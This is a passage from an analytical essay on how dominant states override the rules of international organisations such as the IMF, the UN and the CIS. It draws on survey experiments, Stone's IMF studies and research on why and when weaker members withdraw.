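Carney's own explanation is that the bargain stopped working because great powers had begun to use economic integration as a weapon, coercing others through tariffs, financial infrastructure and supply chains. The United States was also threatening tariffs over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. In terms of the participation constraint, membership had become less valuable in ordinary years and each override more harmful. It probably also mattered that close allies of the United States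 were now among those harmed. Carney said that international law had applied with varying rigour depending on the identity of the accused or the victim, and those allies had usually benefited from this.

Visibility still matters in this account, but its role is to show governments who else is willing to speak out. Carney borrowed an image from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, of a greengrocer under communism who puts a party slogan in his window. Everyone knows the slogan is false, but every shopkeeper displays it to avoid trouble, and together the signs keep the system going. The signs stop people from finding out who else would be willing to say the slogan is false. When one shopkeeper takes his sign down, the others see that somebody has dared to. A prime minister who speaks out on a stage at Davos gives other governments the same information. Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney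 says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, report that the speech won a standing ovation.

Carney wanted joint action to follow. He argued that middle powers negotiating one at a time with a dominant state compete to be the most accommodating. He also said that countries earn the right to take principled stands by making themselves less vulnerable to retaliation, and he listed the steps Canada had taken. It had joined a European defence procurement scheme, signed twelve other trade and security deals on four continents in six months, and concluded new partnerships with China and Qatar. *Analyzing that Davos Speech Through a Financial Market Manager's Lens* (Devlin and Rowlands, 2026) reports that the deal with China lowered tariffs on Canadian canola products, lobster, peas and crabs in exchange for Canada letting in 49,000 electric vehicles.

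So a state may speak plainly partly because its outside options have improved. Once it has found other customers, it risks less by saying what it already knew. One speech can't settle this, and Carney had an obvious interest in presenting a search for new markets as honesty. He was also talking about the international order as a whole, and in the same speech he called Canada's commitment to NATO's mutual defence clause unwavering. A government may therefore announce a rupture and still stay in the organisation where American dominance is greatest.

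### What survey experiments show about publics

Survey experiments can test the part of the argument about voters. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information about an organisation and compare their answers, so any difference beyond chance comes from the information.

In *China's Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey (2024) surveyed 533 people in Brazil and 537 in France. Each read a short article about the election of a new head of a United Nations (UN) body, who was Swiss, Chinese or American depending on the group. The researchers combined answers to several questions into an index of how legitimate respondents believed the UN to be. Compared with a Swiss head, a Chinese one lowered this index by about nine percentage points and an American one by about five. The American effect wasn't statistically significant among the Brazilians alone.

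The articles described no override, but the nationality of the person in charge was enough to make people doubt the organisation. An organisation can evidently lose public trust over influence that has not been detected. Most of the evidence Arias and Hulvey gathered suggests that nationality makes little difference to what these bodies do. They asked 200 people who had worked for international organisations to choose between pairs of hypothetical development projects, which produced 3,214 choices. Telling them that their chief was Chinese or American had no significant effect on their choices. In data on 12,481 real projects at eleven UN agencies between 1988 and 2022, electing a Chinese head did little to direct projects towards China's partners.

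The penalty also fell on the organisation, not on the powerful state. An American head did not significantly harm the standing of the United States, and a Chinese head raised French trust in China by about six points. This weakens the idea that publicity restrains dominant states. If voters blame the UN for an override, the dominant state suffers only to the extent that it needs the UN or members withhold something it wants.

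Other research suggests that this distrust isn't limited to the UN. In their review of the field, *Public opinion and international organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025) report that procedures giving major powers a special say reduce support in other countries. Writing the dominant state's privileges openly into the rules may therefore protect that state from the charge of hypocrisy without making the organisation popular. Results are more mixed on whether people object to an organisation having a lot of authority. The review cites Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2019) among the studies that complicate the expectation that people object.

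Good results can make up for some of the damage from a visible override. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) found that people support organisations more when the outcomes are more democratic, effective and fair. An organisation that visibly does useful work therefore probably has more room for overrides.

The dominant state's own voters matter too, and some of them like it to be in charge. For *At What Cost*, Brutger and Clark (2021) surveyed about 1,875 American adults in July 2020, asking each about either the UN or the World Bank. A control group read only the organisation's stated aims. Others also read about American influence, which in the UN version meant the permanent seat and veto on the Security Council, or about the cost, which for the UN was around $10 billion a year. Everyone then used a five-point scale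 to say whether American funding should rise, fall or stay the same.

Information about the cost reduced support for funding by 0.155 points. Information about influence raised it by 0.101 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When people read both, the effects seemed to cancel out. Conservatives reacted more favourably than liberals to the information about influence, by about half a point on the scale for the World Bank. Liberals reacted slightly negatively, apparently because they thought the arrangement unfair.

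In Stone's theory, publicity is a penalty for the dominant state, but an American president with conservative supporters might gain at home by showing that the United States gets its way. Such a president would have less reason to hide an override and might even exaggerate one. The same news would reach voters in the weaker member states, whose reaction Brutger and Clark didn't measure.

None of these experiments shows that a government would leave. The respondents reacted to a few sentences, and nobody asked them to give up the organisation's benefits. The treatments also described standing features of an organisation, such as a veto or the nationality of its head, rather than a broken rule. Brutger and Clark cite a comparison of 162 paired experiments in which officials and other elites reacted in the same direction as the public 98 percent of the time. This makes it more likely that ministers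 share their voters' dislike of domination, but ministers who strongly dislike an organisation may still need it.

Voters may not connect an override with the organisation where it happened. Dellmuth and Tallberg describe research by Koru and Mutz, who surveyed the same Americans five times and found that their views of international organisations were stable and rarely distinguished between them. If that holds elsewhere, a scandal at one organisation could go almost unnoticed or add slightly to people's distrust of all of them.

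### Would secrecy protect the organisation?

If publicity does the damage, discretion should help, and to some extent it does. Morse argues that informal bodies of technical officials are coping better with the current volume of false information than large treaty organisations are. One example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The public hardly notices such bodies, so politicians gain little by attacking them, and they make dull material for disinformation. Morse adds that they are less accountable and transparent, since citizens and legislators have no direct oversight. These bodies also escape attention because they are boring, which is different from hiding something scandalous, and an important override is seldom boring.

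Secrecy reduces the damage from each override that stays hidden, but it also makes years without a visible override less reassuring. The member in the earlier example began with a 20 percent suspicion that the dominant state was a habitual offender. If it sees no override for five years, and would have seen any that occurred, its suspicion falls to about 1 percent. If nine overrides in ten stay hidden, the same five years lower its suspicion only to about 17 percent.

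Now suppose that one override comes to light in each organisation in the sixth year. In the open organisation, the member concludes that overrides will happen in about 12 percent of years, and it stays, because the organisation's record makes this override look like an exception. In the secretive organisation, the member's estimate rises to just over 30 percent, and it leaves.

| | Every override visible | One in ten visible |
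|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a habitual offender at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Suspicion after five years with no override seen | 1% | 17% |
| Suspicion after one is seen in year six | 6% | 50% |
| Share of years in which the member then expects overrides | 12% | 30% |

An organisation also needs a public record to defend itself against false accusations. Arias and Hulvey recount how the Trump administration called the WHO a propaganda tool for China and suspended American funding while it reviewed China's influence there. An organisation accused in this way can reply with minutes, votes and staff assessments if it has published them. Otherwise it can only ask for people's trust, which the accusation has already damaged. The experiments in France and Brazil suggest that many people will suspect capture whether or not there has been any.

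Members could try to get the advantages of both secrecy and disclosure by revealing overrides to governments but not to the public. Governments could then judge how often overrides happened and coordinate a response, without voters forcing them into a quarrel. This arrangement would last only until somebody leaked an override. Farrell and Finnemore observed that hundreds of thousands of Americans had access to classified documents, and that voters accept secrets more readily than lies. After a leak, governments would have to explain both the override and why they had helped to conceal it.

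A dominant state that often overrides the rules gains more from secrecy than one that rarely does, because an open record would show how each had behaved. Weaker members might therefore treat a demand for secrecy as a warning sign. But that sign is unreliable when a restrained state would also have good reasons to ask for secrecy, as in a project whose secrets rivals wanted to steal.

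## What did overrides at the IMF cost?

Stone studied the IMF's handling of six financial crises: Mexico in 1995, Indonesia and Korea in 1997, Russia and Brazil in 1998, and Argentina in 2001. The IMF keeps much of its decision-making in such crises secret, but Stone saw classified documents and interviewed current and former officials. The IMF published only a summary of his study because the full version draws on the classified material.

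### What powerful members did in six crises

In each crisis, the government in trouble asked for a sum it thought was politically feasible. IMF managers consulted the G7 finance officials and took the loan to the Executive Board only when they were sure of a comfortable majority. The directors still argued more about the size of these loans than about anything else, and some abstained, but an abstention doesn't stop a loan. Even with the files, Stone sometimes found it very difficult to reconstruct how the officials had arrived at the final figure.

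Setting aside the lending cap probably did the other members little harm. A larger loan lets the borrower make smaller cuts in the short run. It is also more likely to stop a crisis, and most members gain when a crisis doesn't spread.

The Board's ignorance was a more serious problem. IMF staff regularly visit every member and report to the Board, partly to warn it of trouble. In all six cases, their reports gave no warning that anyone could have used to prepare. Officials didn't trust the Board with confidential information, governments resisted criticism of their own economies, and the staff had to support management's view in front of the directors. A Board that learns so little in advance can't do much when a crisis breaks out, which gives the G7 another reason to settle matters elsewhere.

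Outside governments also shaped the conditions of the IMF's loans to Korea and Indonesia. The IMF has formal procedures to protect its staff's independence, but Stone found that informal intervention by G7 officials reached a high point during the Asian crisis. The United States had the dominant role, especially over structural conditions, which go beyond budget and money supply targets and require changes in how an economy works. Indonesia's agreement of January 1998, for example, committed President Suharto to dismantle a clove monopoly run by one of his sons. Many Indonesians welcomed this, but a newspaper photograph of the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus, standing over Suharto with folded arms during the signing made the agreement look like a surrender.

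Powerful members intervened to get easier treatment for Russia and Argentina. The IMF pays out a loan in instalments, and each payment depends on targets the borrower has accepted. If the borrower hasn't met a target by the review date, payments stop unless the Board grants a waiver or changes the target. Members who want leniency therefore have to persuade management to propose a waiver, and Stone reports that major shareholders frequently pressed for one. He judges that enforcement was weak throughout in both countries, and that this created the conditions for Russia's crisis in 1998 and Argentina's in 2001.

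None of these four borrowers was likely to resist. Russia and Argentina were getting what they wanted. Korea and Indonesia weren't, but they were running out of foreign currency, which made it a very bad time to leave. Japan and the large European states had better alternatives, but in most of the crises they broadly agreed with the United States. The six crises are therefore mainly examples of rich states overriding the rules together, and are poor evidence of what the United States would have lost by overriding its rich allies.

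### Favoured borrowers got shorter suspensions

Six large crises are too few to show whether leniency followed a pattern, so Stone also collected monthly data on 26 post-communist countries during the 1990s for his book *Lending Credibility*. He measured how long a country couldn't draw IMF money after missing its targets, which he calls the punishment interval. Large countries and those that received a lot of American aid had shorter intervals, even after he allowed for their economic policies and domestic politics. Aid from other rich countries made no difference.

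Leniency also affected how governments behaved. *Reforming the IMF?* (Stone 2000), a short summary of the results, reports that governments with less to fear from suspension ran higher deficits and had higher inflation, and that their central banks issued more credit. Inflation differed more between a very large country, such as Russia, and a very small one, such as Slovakia, than between a very left-wing government and a very right-wing one. Size is a crude measure of favour, since large countries differ from small ones in many other ways, so the result for American aid is better evidence. Stone also found that the IMF reduced inflation even in the biggest countries, so overrides reduced the Fund's usefulness but did not eliminate it.

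*The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) does a similar analysis of 53 African countries between 1990 and 2000. Africa is a hard test for a theory about influence because few African governments had much. Suspensions followed the rules fairly closely. For example, when a country's foreign reserves fell sharply, the IMF tended to stop paying, usually automatically. But a fall in reserves did not predict how long the suspension lasted. Restarting payments requires a decision by the Board, and the best predictors of the suspension's length were the borrower's ties to the United States, France and Britain.

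Two of these ties were membership in the CFA franc zone and membership in the Commonwealth. The first is a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees, and the second is an association of mostly former British colonies.

| Tie to a powerful member | Best estimate of the effect on a suspension | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Most US aid in Africa, compared with least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | 4.7 months shorter |
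| Membership of the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | 6 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | 12 months shorter | 2 weeks shorter |

Countries that voted most like France at the United Nations also had suspensions at least seven months shorter than those that voted least like it. Egypt probably accounts for much of the estimate for American aid, because it received about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, when the African average was $32 million. A one-standard-deviation increase in aid shortened suspensions by anywhere from less than one month to three and a half months.

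Better economic policies don't seem to explain how the IMF treated members of the CFA zone and the Commonwealth. Stone controls for policy as well as he can, and he points out that better policies should also have kept these countries in good standing for longer before a suspension, which didn't happen.

A more serious defence of leniency is that cutting off a fragile government could lead to a coup. Africa had 71 attempted coups in these eleven years, 25 of them successful, so Stone could test this. He found no evidence that suspending a programme made a coup more likely. But governments that depended on a parliament lasted at least four months longer when their programmes were in good standing, so their leaders had a strong reason to ask a patron for help.

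Borrowers with American support also fell out of good standing with the IMF more often. Countries that received no US aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was at its highest. The equivalent results for countries with ties to France and Britain were too imprecise to be strong evidence.

Stone attributes this to a commitment problem. The IMF's main shareholders want it to enforce its conditions, because enforcement discourages reckless policies. But cutting off an ally would immediately hurt the shareholders' own interests, and borrowers know it, so the threat to cut off an important country isn't credible. In Stone's formal model, everyone would gain if the Fund could bind itself to punish all borrowers equally. Even the favoured borrowers would gain, because they could then commit to stable policies.

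The dominant state also loses from overrides. In *Lending Credibility*, Stone argues that the most important US goal in the region was a democratic Russia with a market economy, but that the United States undermined Russian reform by continually shielding Russia from the IMF's conditions. In return, it received some short-term concessions from Moscow. An administration may think this worthwhile if it gets the concessions and its successors deal with the damage, so such losses only weakly restrain overrides.

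In these early works, Stone proposed making the IMF as independent as a central bank. This would solve the commitment problem, but if his later theory is right, the United States would probably not accept a Fund that it couldn't override in an emergency. In the study of the six crises, he recommended opening the IMF's old files and internal correspondence instead. He argued that formal procedural changes would do little by themselves, and that publicity had best protected the independence of other organisations, such as central banks.

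Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, doubt that the wider research shows American dominance at all. Much of it measures how close a borrower is to the United States by how similarly the two vote in the UN General Assembly. Copelovitch and Powers also compared the treaties that countries had signed and the organisations they had joined. On the treaty measure, countries further from the United States were more likely to get a new programme and got larger ones, the opposite of what American dominance would predict. The results on conditions fit American dominance better. Countries closer to the United States faced fewer conditions on three of the four measures, but on two of those three, closeness to the five largest shareholders as a group predicted the number about equally well. Stone's findings on suspensions mostly still stand, because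 Copelovitch and Powers did not study enforcement and because Stone's result for the United States rests on aid. It is less clear that favouritism shows American control, because France and Britain helped their own clients in Africa and the G7 usually agreed in the six crises. The best remaining evidence of a separate American influence is that in both of Stone's datasets US aid shortened suspensions and aid from other donors did not.

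### Private lenders did not follow

The IMF rarely lends enough to cover what a country in crisis needs, so it hopes its loans will lead private investors to provide money too, which economists call a catalytic effect. Stone argues that a loan alone is weak evidence that the borrower can repay, because the Fund doesn't have to worry about default as a commercial bank would. The loan should reassure investors only if they expect the Fund to enforce its conditions, so it will reassure them less if they know the borrower has powerful allies.

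Stone found that loans to countries important to the world financial system did not attract private capital. Governments often had to arrange what he calls concerted lending by private institutions in the creditor countries. In late December 1997, for example, G7 governments pressed their banks to keep renewing short-term loans to Korea. The governments that had weakened the Fund's credibility therefore had to do more of the work of arranging loans themselves.

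Stone calls this failure a key symptom of the damage to the IMF's credibility, but the six crises can't show that the damage caused it. Investors avoid a country in a deep crisis whether or not they trust the IMF, and there were no equally severe crises without exceptions to compare these with. The post-communist data are better evidence because they cover many countries with different degrees of protection from suspension. Where suspension was less likely or shorter, Stone found that people and firms expected higher inflation, the currency lost value, and the central bank's reserves fell faster.

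### Countries that insured themselves

A government that doubts the IMF will treat it well can build up its own foreign reserves. In *The IMF As a Biased Global Insurance Mechanism*, Lipscy and Lee (2018) describe the Fund as an insurer that is more generous to politically influential members. Insurance can make people careless, which economists call moral hazard, and at the IMF this effect should be stronger for influential governments. They can hold few reserves and tolerate risky lending because they expect a generous rescue, while governments without influence have to be careful.

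An example with invented numbers shows when a country would build extra reserves. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year, and that a crisis costs it 20 if the IMF treats it well and 60 if the IMF treats it badly. Extra reserves cost 1 a year to hold and limit the loss to 15 either way. If the country is sure of good treatment, the reserves save it an average of only 0.25 a year, which is less than they cost, so it won't hold them. If it is sure of bad treatment, they save it 2.25. It will start building reserves once it puts the chance of bad treatment above 37.5 percent, and watching a neighbour suffer an override may be enough to raise its estimate that far.

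In data from 1980 to 2010, Lipscy and Lee found that countries with more political influence over the IMF held lower reserves and had more frequent financial crises. For stronger evidence of causation, they also studied Taiwan, which lost its place in the Fund in 1980 when the People's Republic of China took the Chinese seat. They compared Taiwan with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other economies that had resembled it before the expulsion. Taiwan's reserves grew from about $2 billion in 1980 to more than $70 billion in 1987, a sharp rise compared with the synthetic control, and its financial policies became exceptionally conservative.

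Insurance against the loss of the IMF can't explain all of that growth. Taiwan had very large trade surpluses in the 1980s. The United States had also just broken off diplomatic relations and ended its defence treaty with the island, which gave Taiwan other reasons to save. And Taiwan had lost the Fund's help altogether, while a country like Korea could still expect help on unpleasant terms. Taiwan is still good evidence that governments insure themselves when they can't rely on the IMF, but an ordinary member would probably save less.

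Korea's own reserves rose from about $20 billion at the end of 1997 to about $260 billion ten years later. Insurance was again only one motive, because buying dollars also kept the won cheap, which helped exporters.

Reserves are an expensive form of insurance. If a government pays 5 percent on its own debt and earns 3 percent on foreign bonds, holding $200 billion costs it $4 billion a year. The United States doesn't pay this cost and may even benefit, since governments keep much of their reserves in US government bonds, which helps it borrow cheaply. In the longer run, though, the United States loses influence, because a country with large reserves is less likely to need an IMF loan with conditions attached.

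### Asian alternatives to the IMF

Governments can also insure one another. In September 1997 Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund of about $100 billion that would not include the United States. Japan made the proposal before Indonesia and Korea agreed to their IMF programmes, at the end of October and in December respectively, so it was not a protest against those programmes.

Asian governments resented how little the United States had done for Thailand's rescue in August, the only major one of the crisis so far. Washington had lent Mexico billions of dollars in 1995 but put none of its own money into the Thai package, to which Japan contributed $4 billion. The Japanese proposal was therefore at least as much a reaction to the United States doing too little as to its interference. This fits Copelovitch and Powers's observation that other IMF members often worry more that the United States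 hasn't exhausted its outside options before the Fund acts than that it will use them.

The United States and the IMF opposed the plan, arguing that a second lender with softer conditions would undermine the IMF. China, wary of Japanese leadership, didn't support it either, and by November the proposal had failed. The United States had kept weaker members from gaining a better alternative to the IMF, and the rivalry between China and Japan made this much easier.

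The Chiang Mai Initiative was more clearly a reaction to the crisis programmes. In May 2000 the finance ministers of China, Japan, Korea and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations met in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and agreed on a network of swap lines, under which one country promises to lend foreign currency to another. Many of them wanted to avoid a repeat of 1997. Yet a member could draw only 10 percent of its line unless it had an IMF programme. The likely lenders, above all Japan and China, wanted assurance that they would be repaid but didn't want to impose conditions on their neighbours themselves. They found the IMF useful for much the same reason as the United States did.

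The members later combined the swap lines into a single pool, now $240 billion, and raised the share available without an IMF programme to 40 percent. But they have been reluctant to use the Chiang Mai arrangements, and no member drew on them when Korea ran short of dollars in October 2008 or in the pandemic of 2020. Korea instead obtained a $30 billion swap line from the US Federal Reserve, so it avoided going back to the IMF but still depended on American help.

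### Why nobody left

No sizeable country left the IMF over these episodes. Malaysia came closest to open defiance when it refused an IMF programme and imposed capital controls in September 1998, against the prevailing advice, but it remained a member.

Members had very little to gain by leaving the IMF, so the fact that they stayed doesn't show that the overrides were well within what they would bear. The IMF attaches conditions only to its loans, so a member can avoid them by not borrowing. In the earlier calculation, this reduces the probability of a harmful override almost to zero. The member still keeps its vote, the right to ask for a loan in an emergency, and its eligibility for the World Bank, which admits only IMF members. Departures would be a better measure of discontent in an organisation whose members couldn't avoid overrides by declining its services.

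At the IMF, a better measure is how much members borrow. Korea finished repaying its crisis loan ahead of schedule in 2001, Thailand did so in 2003 and Indonesia in 2006. The Fund depended heavily on interest from its loans, and by 2008 it had so few borrowers that it decided to cut about 380 jobs and sell some of its gold. Resentment only partly explains the fall in borrowing, since private credit was unusually cheap in those years and other countries repaid early too.

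The decline ended within months, when the global financial crisis spread in late 2008 and Hungary, Ukraine and Iceland turned to the IMF. In April 2009 the leaders of the Group of Twenty large economies agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. Korea, Thailand and Indonesia got through the crisis without an IMF programme.

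## When do weaker members leave, and what do they do short of leaving?

The IMF's members had little to gain by leaving it, but states rarely leave other organisations either. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) used news reports and archives to count withdrawals from 534 formal organisations, meaning those with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. They found 387 between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four a year worldwide, and the number hasn't been rising. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they report that only 90 of these organisations ever lost a member this way. In a given year, a country had about a 2 percent chance of withdrawing from at least one of them.

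### What comes before a withdrawal

A government is more likely to withdraw when its policy preferences have moved away from the average of the other members, and when it is losing power relative to other states. A government whose preferences are far from the average has little hope of getting its way inside the organisation, so it turns to stronger tactics. A declining state expects to have less leverage later, so it has reason to use what it has now, while a rising state can wait.

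About two-thirds of withdrawals are attempts to negotiate some change, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count. Governments carry out only about one in ten threats to leave, and half of those that leave come back. The Netherlands, for example, left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 during a dispute over quotas and returned in 1962, after reforms. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It obtained lower costs and called off its departure before it took effect. Such concessions are usually limited, because exit alone rarely brings about deep reform.

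Leaving also hurts the state that leaves. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that after a country exits, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it wins a temporary seat on the UN Security Council less often. Some of this damage may come from the quarrel or crisis that led to the exit. But a government that expects such losses has a reason to put up with a few overrides before leaving.

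Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas don't identify domination by one member as a cause of withdrawal. Their results don't rule it out, because when an organisation follows one state's wishes, some members will want very different policies and may look like outliers. But their measure compares a government with the average of the other members, not with the strongest one, so it can't show how often this happens.

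*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) lists Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that leave most often. These are not the obvious victims of domination. Their frequent exits fit the participation constraint, because rich countries tend to have better outside options. They also belong to many organisations, so they have more to leave.

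In data on 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014, Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild find that governments were more likely to leave organisations in which they could be outvoted or which had delegated tasks to an independent staff. The effect was stronger for democracies, whose leaders have to answer to voters for decisions they couldn't block. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who collected the data, tested in several ways for a link between an organisation's powers and withdrawal, but found nothing systematic.

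Even if Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild are right, an organisation can be powerful without being dominated by one state. Powerful states have left UN organisations because weaker members had more control than those states would accept. Britain left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1985 after most members rejected its proposals on how to finance and distribute projects. The United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1995 after the majority and the staff had both resisted its demands.

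Few weaker members have clearly left an organisation to escape a dominant one, and those cases involved much more than an override. Poland left the IMF in 1950, complaining that the Fund served the US government. But Poland was by then under Soviet control, and other Eastern European states were leaving global organisations at about the same time. Georgia left the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) in 2009, the year after it fought a war with Russia. Even then, it reportedly asked to remain in some of the CIS's agreements.

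### Choosing which agreements to sign

Georgia could ask for this because CIS members choose their agreements one by one. *Informal governance and participation in non-democratic international organizations* (Libman and Obydenkova, 2013) measures each member's commitment by counting the agreements it signed without reservations between 1991 and 2010. The count covers twelve former Soviet republics, including Russia, and is broken down by six policy areas and four five-year periods.

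When a country moved one point towards autocracy on a seven-point scale, it signed four to eight more agreements in each policy area and period, depending on which other factors the calculation controlled for. A one-point advance on a market reform scale that runs from 1 to 4.3 was associated with 12 to 25 more agreements. Democratising states therefore signed fewer agreements, but energy-independent members tended to sign more, so states that refused were probably not mainly trying to limit their dependence on Russia.

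Signing an agreement usually committed a CIS member to very little. Governments signed agreements, ignored them and then often signed identical ones a few years later. Signing showed goodwill towards Moscow, which in return offered cheap energy, access to the Russian labour market and favourable coverage on Russian television. Libman told IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, that every post-Soviet regional organisation before 2010 had major gaps in implementation. Counting signatures therefore identifies members that refused to sign but misses those that signed and did nothing, which may be the more important kind of partial exit.

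This arrangement suits weaker members until the dominant state faces a crisis. The CIS agreements, if enforced, would severely restrict members, often in Russia's favour. Libman and Obydenkova argue that Russia leaves this framework dormant in ordinary times and tries to revive it in a crisis. For instance, after mass protests over falsified elections brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan in the early 2000s, Russia expanded the work of the CIS's election observers. They endorsed some falsified elections and criticised some legitimate ones, which put pressure on governments that Moscow disliked. A member that plans to ignore an agreement therefore risks the dominant state insisting on it later.

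### Taking business to a rival

Members can also stay in an organisation but use it less once another offers the same service. In 2016 China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) with 57 founding members, although the United States had publicly urged countries not to join. Thirty-one of the founders had borrowed from the World Bank since 1992.

After 2016, these countries each took on, on average, about 0.66 fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects a year than expected from their earlier borrowing and the experience of other borrowers, a drop of about 22 percent. The number of their World Bank projects in other fields, such as health and education, didn't fall. The AIIB had not yet concentrated on those fields, so the founders still needed the World Bank for them.

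The drop also appeared among founders that had not yet received an AIIB project. Having an alternative seems to have been enough to make them less interested in the World Bank, or more willing to show dissatisfaction with it. But the evidence for a lasting shift is weak. The effect had faded by 2019, the pandemic makes 2020 hard to interpret, and the amount borrowed fell less clearly than the number of projects.

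American dominance was probably only part of the AIIB founders' motive. The World Bank takes more than two years on average to go from a project's concept to the first payment, and its loans come with extensive social and environmental standards. The AIIB takes about seven months from concept to approval, and although approval comes before the first payment, the difference is still large. A government might prefer the faster lender even if no state dominated the World Bank.

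A dominant state may punish members for joining a rival organisation, though mainly if they are its friends. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2024), in *In-Group Punishment in International Relations*, studied how the US representative at the World Bank voted on new projects after the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a rival lender, was founded. The representative became more likely to oppose or abstain on projects in AIIB founders that were close to the United States, but not on projects in other founders. The United States can't block an ordinary World Bank loan alone, so these votes probably did more to express displeasure than to block the loans. A close ally would still have to consider that the dominant state might retaliate in another organisation where its vote counted for more.

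### Resisting from inside

Members that have no rival to turn to can still make overrides harder. *The power of the "weak" and international organizations* (Snidal, Hale and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of studies on how they do it. Cuba, for example, has used its role as a broker at the United Nations to build coalitions that help it resist American pressure. Such coalitions may still achieve little. In Cuba's best-known success, the UN General Assembly voted 187 to 2 in 2024 for an end to the US embargo, but the embargo stayed in place.

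Other governments resist by skipping votes. In the same collection, Julia Morse and Bridget Coggins show that weaker states sometimes do this in the General Assembly when a powerful country is likely to punish them for voting against it. An absence denies the powerful country a vote of support and gives it less to complain about than open opposition would, though it doesn't defeat the country's proposal.

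Withholding approval works best when the dominant state needs an endorsement. Russia sought backing for its 2008 war with Georgia from three regional organisations whose members were mostly the same. The Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, condemned Georgia but refused any joint action on recognising the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, only expressed concern. The Commonwealth of Independent States summit made no statement about the war. Many of these governments depended heavily on Russia, yet they withheld an approval that it couldn't produce alone. They could do much less about Russian troops, because Russia could keep them in place without an endorsement.

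Formal rules sometimes give a weaker member a stronger way to resist. The European Union can adopt sanctions only if every member agrees, so a small state can hold out for concessions that it could not obtain through its wealth or military strength. It can therefore use the threat of a veto to win some of what members of other organisations would seek by threatening to leave.

### Why nobody knows the threshold

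None of this research establishes how many overrides, or how severe an override, it takes to make weaker members leave. One reason is that members have different alternatives to membership, so an override that drives one state out may lead another to protest but stay.

Members' decisions to leave also affect one another, because an organisation's value depends on who belongs to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten weaker members each get 5 a year from an organisation whose dominant state often overrides the rules, and that each departure lowers this by 0.5. Those who leave can form an alternative that gives each of them 1 a year for every member it has. The first to leave would get 1 instead of 5, so nobody wants to go first. But once three have left, a fourth would get 4 outside and only 3.5 inside, so it leaves and the rest follow. At the same rate of overrides, all ten may stay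 or all ten may leave, depending on whether they expect others to leave with them.

Members sometimes leave one after another or as a group. Britain left UNIDO in 2012, and eight other countries followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that losing a leading member may have made the organisation less useful to the others, but also that they may all have shared the same complaint. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States together in January 2025, so none of them had to go first. The organisation had suspended them after military coups, and the three now have their own alliance.

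Most exits don't spread in this way. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals generally cause organisations to collapse. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argues that the danger of collapse rises when a larger share of the members leaves, because this signals problems that are hard to fix from inside. A dominant state that loses a few members without much harm could therefore be wrong to conclude that it can safely lose more.

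Slow disengagement makes the threshold even harder to find, because the exit has no clear date. Ukraine helped found the CIS in 1991 but never ratified its charter. It withdrew its representatives from CIS bodies in 2018 and has been cancelling CIS agreements a few at a time. A researcher could date Ukraine's exit to any of several years, and each choice would make a different Russian action look like the cause.

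### How a right to leave makes joining easier

Before they join, states that can't predict how far the dominant state will go may want a guaranteed way out. More than half of formal international organisations have a withdrawal clause in their founding treaty. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that these clauses work as insurance for states that expect to lose votes.

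Their model has two blocs, a weak bloc and a core that can pass any policy without the weak bloc's consent. Suppose the organisation's initial policies are worth 10 to the weak bloc, and leaving without a legal right to do so would cost it 5. Once everyone has joined, the core can adopt new policies that transfer up to 15 from the weak bloc to itself, because a transfer of 15 leaves the weak bloc at −5 whether it stays or leaves. The weak bloc foresees this, so it never joins.

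If the weak bloc is free to leave, the core can take no more than 10, because the bloc would leave if the core took more. The bloc therefore ends up no worse off than if the organisation had never existed. A veto would protect the bloc better, because it could then keep the whole 10, but the core prefers to offer a right to leave because that still lets it take something. In practice, the core might take less than 10, either because norms restrain it or because it doesn't know exactly when the bloc would leave.

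A member that could profit by leaving doesn't need the clause to make its threat to leave credible. Suppose the weak bloc would lose 5 by leaving but gain 6, perhaps because the others would keep restraining themselves while it no longer had to. The core can then take at most 9, because it has to leave the weak bloc the net 1 that the bloc could get by leaving.

If this reasoning is right, exit clauses should be more common where a state can be outvoted. Daßler and colleagues checked 264 organisations created since 1944 and found this pattern.

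| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

Weighted voting, which the IMF and the World Bank use, usually favours the powerful, so it makes sense that weaker members would ask for the protection of an exit clause most often in organisations that use it. Daßler and colleagues don't claim that the voting rule causes the clause, since founders choose both at the same time. In one of their examples of the bargaining, developing countries negotiating the International Seabed Authority feared that weighted voting would favour rich ones, and they ended up with both majority voting and an exit clause.

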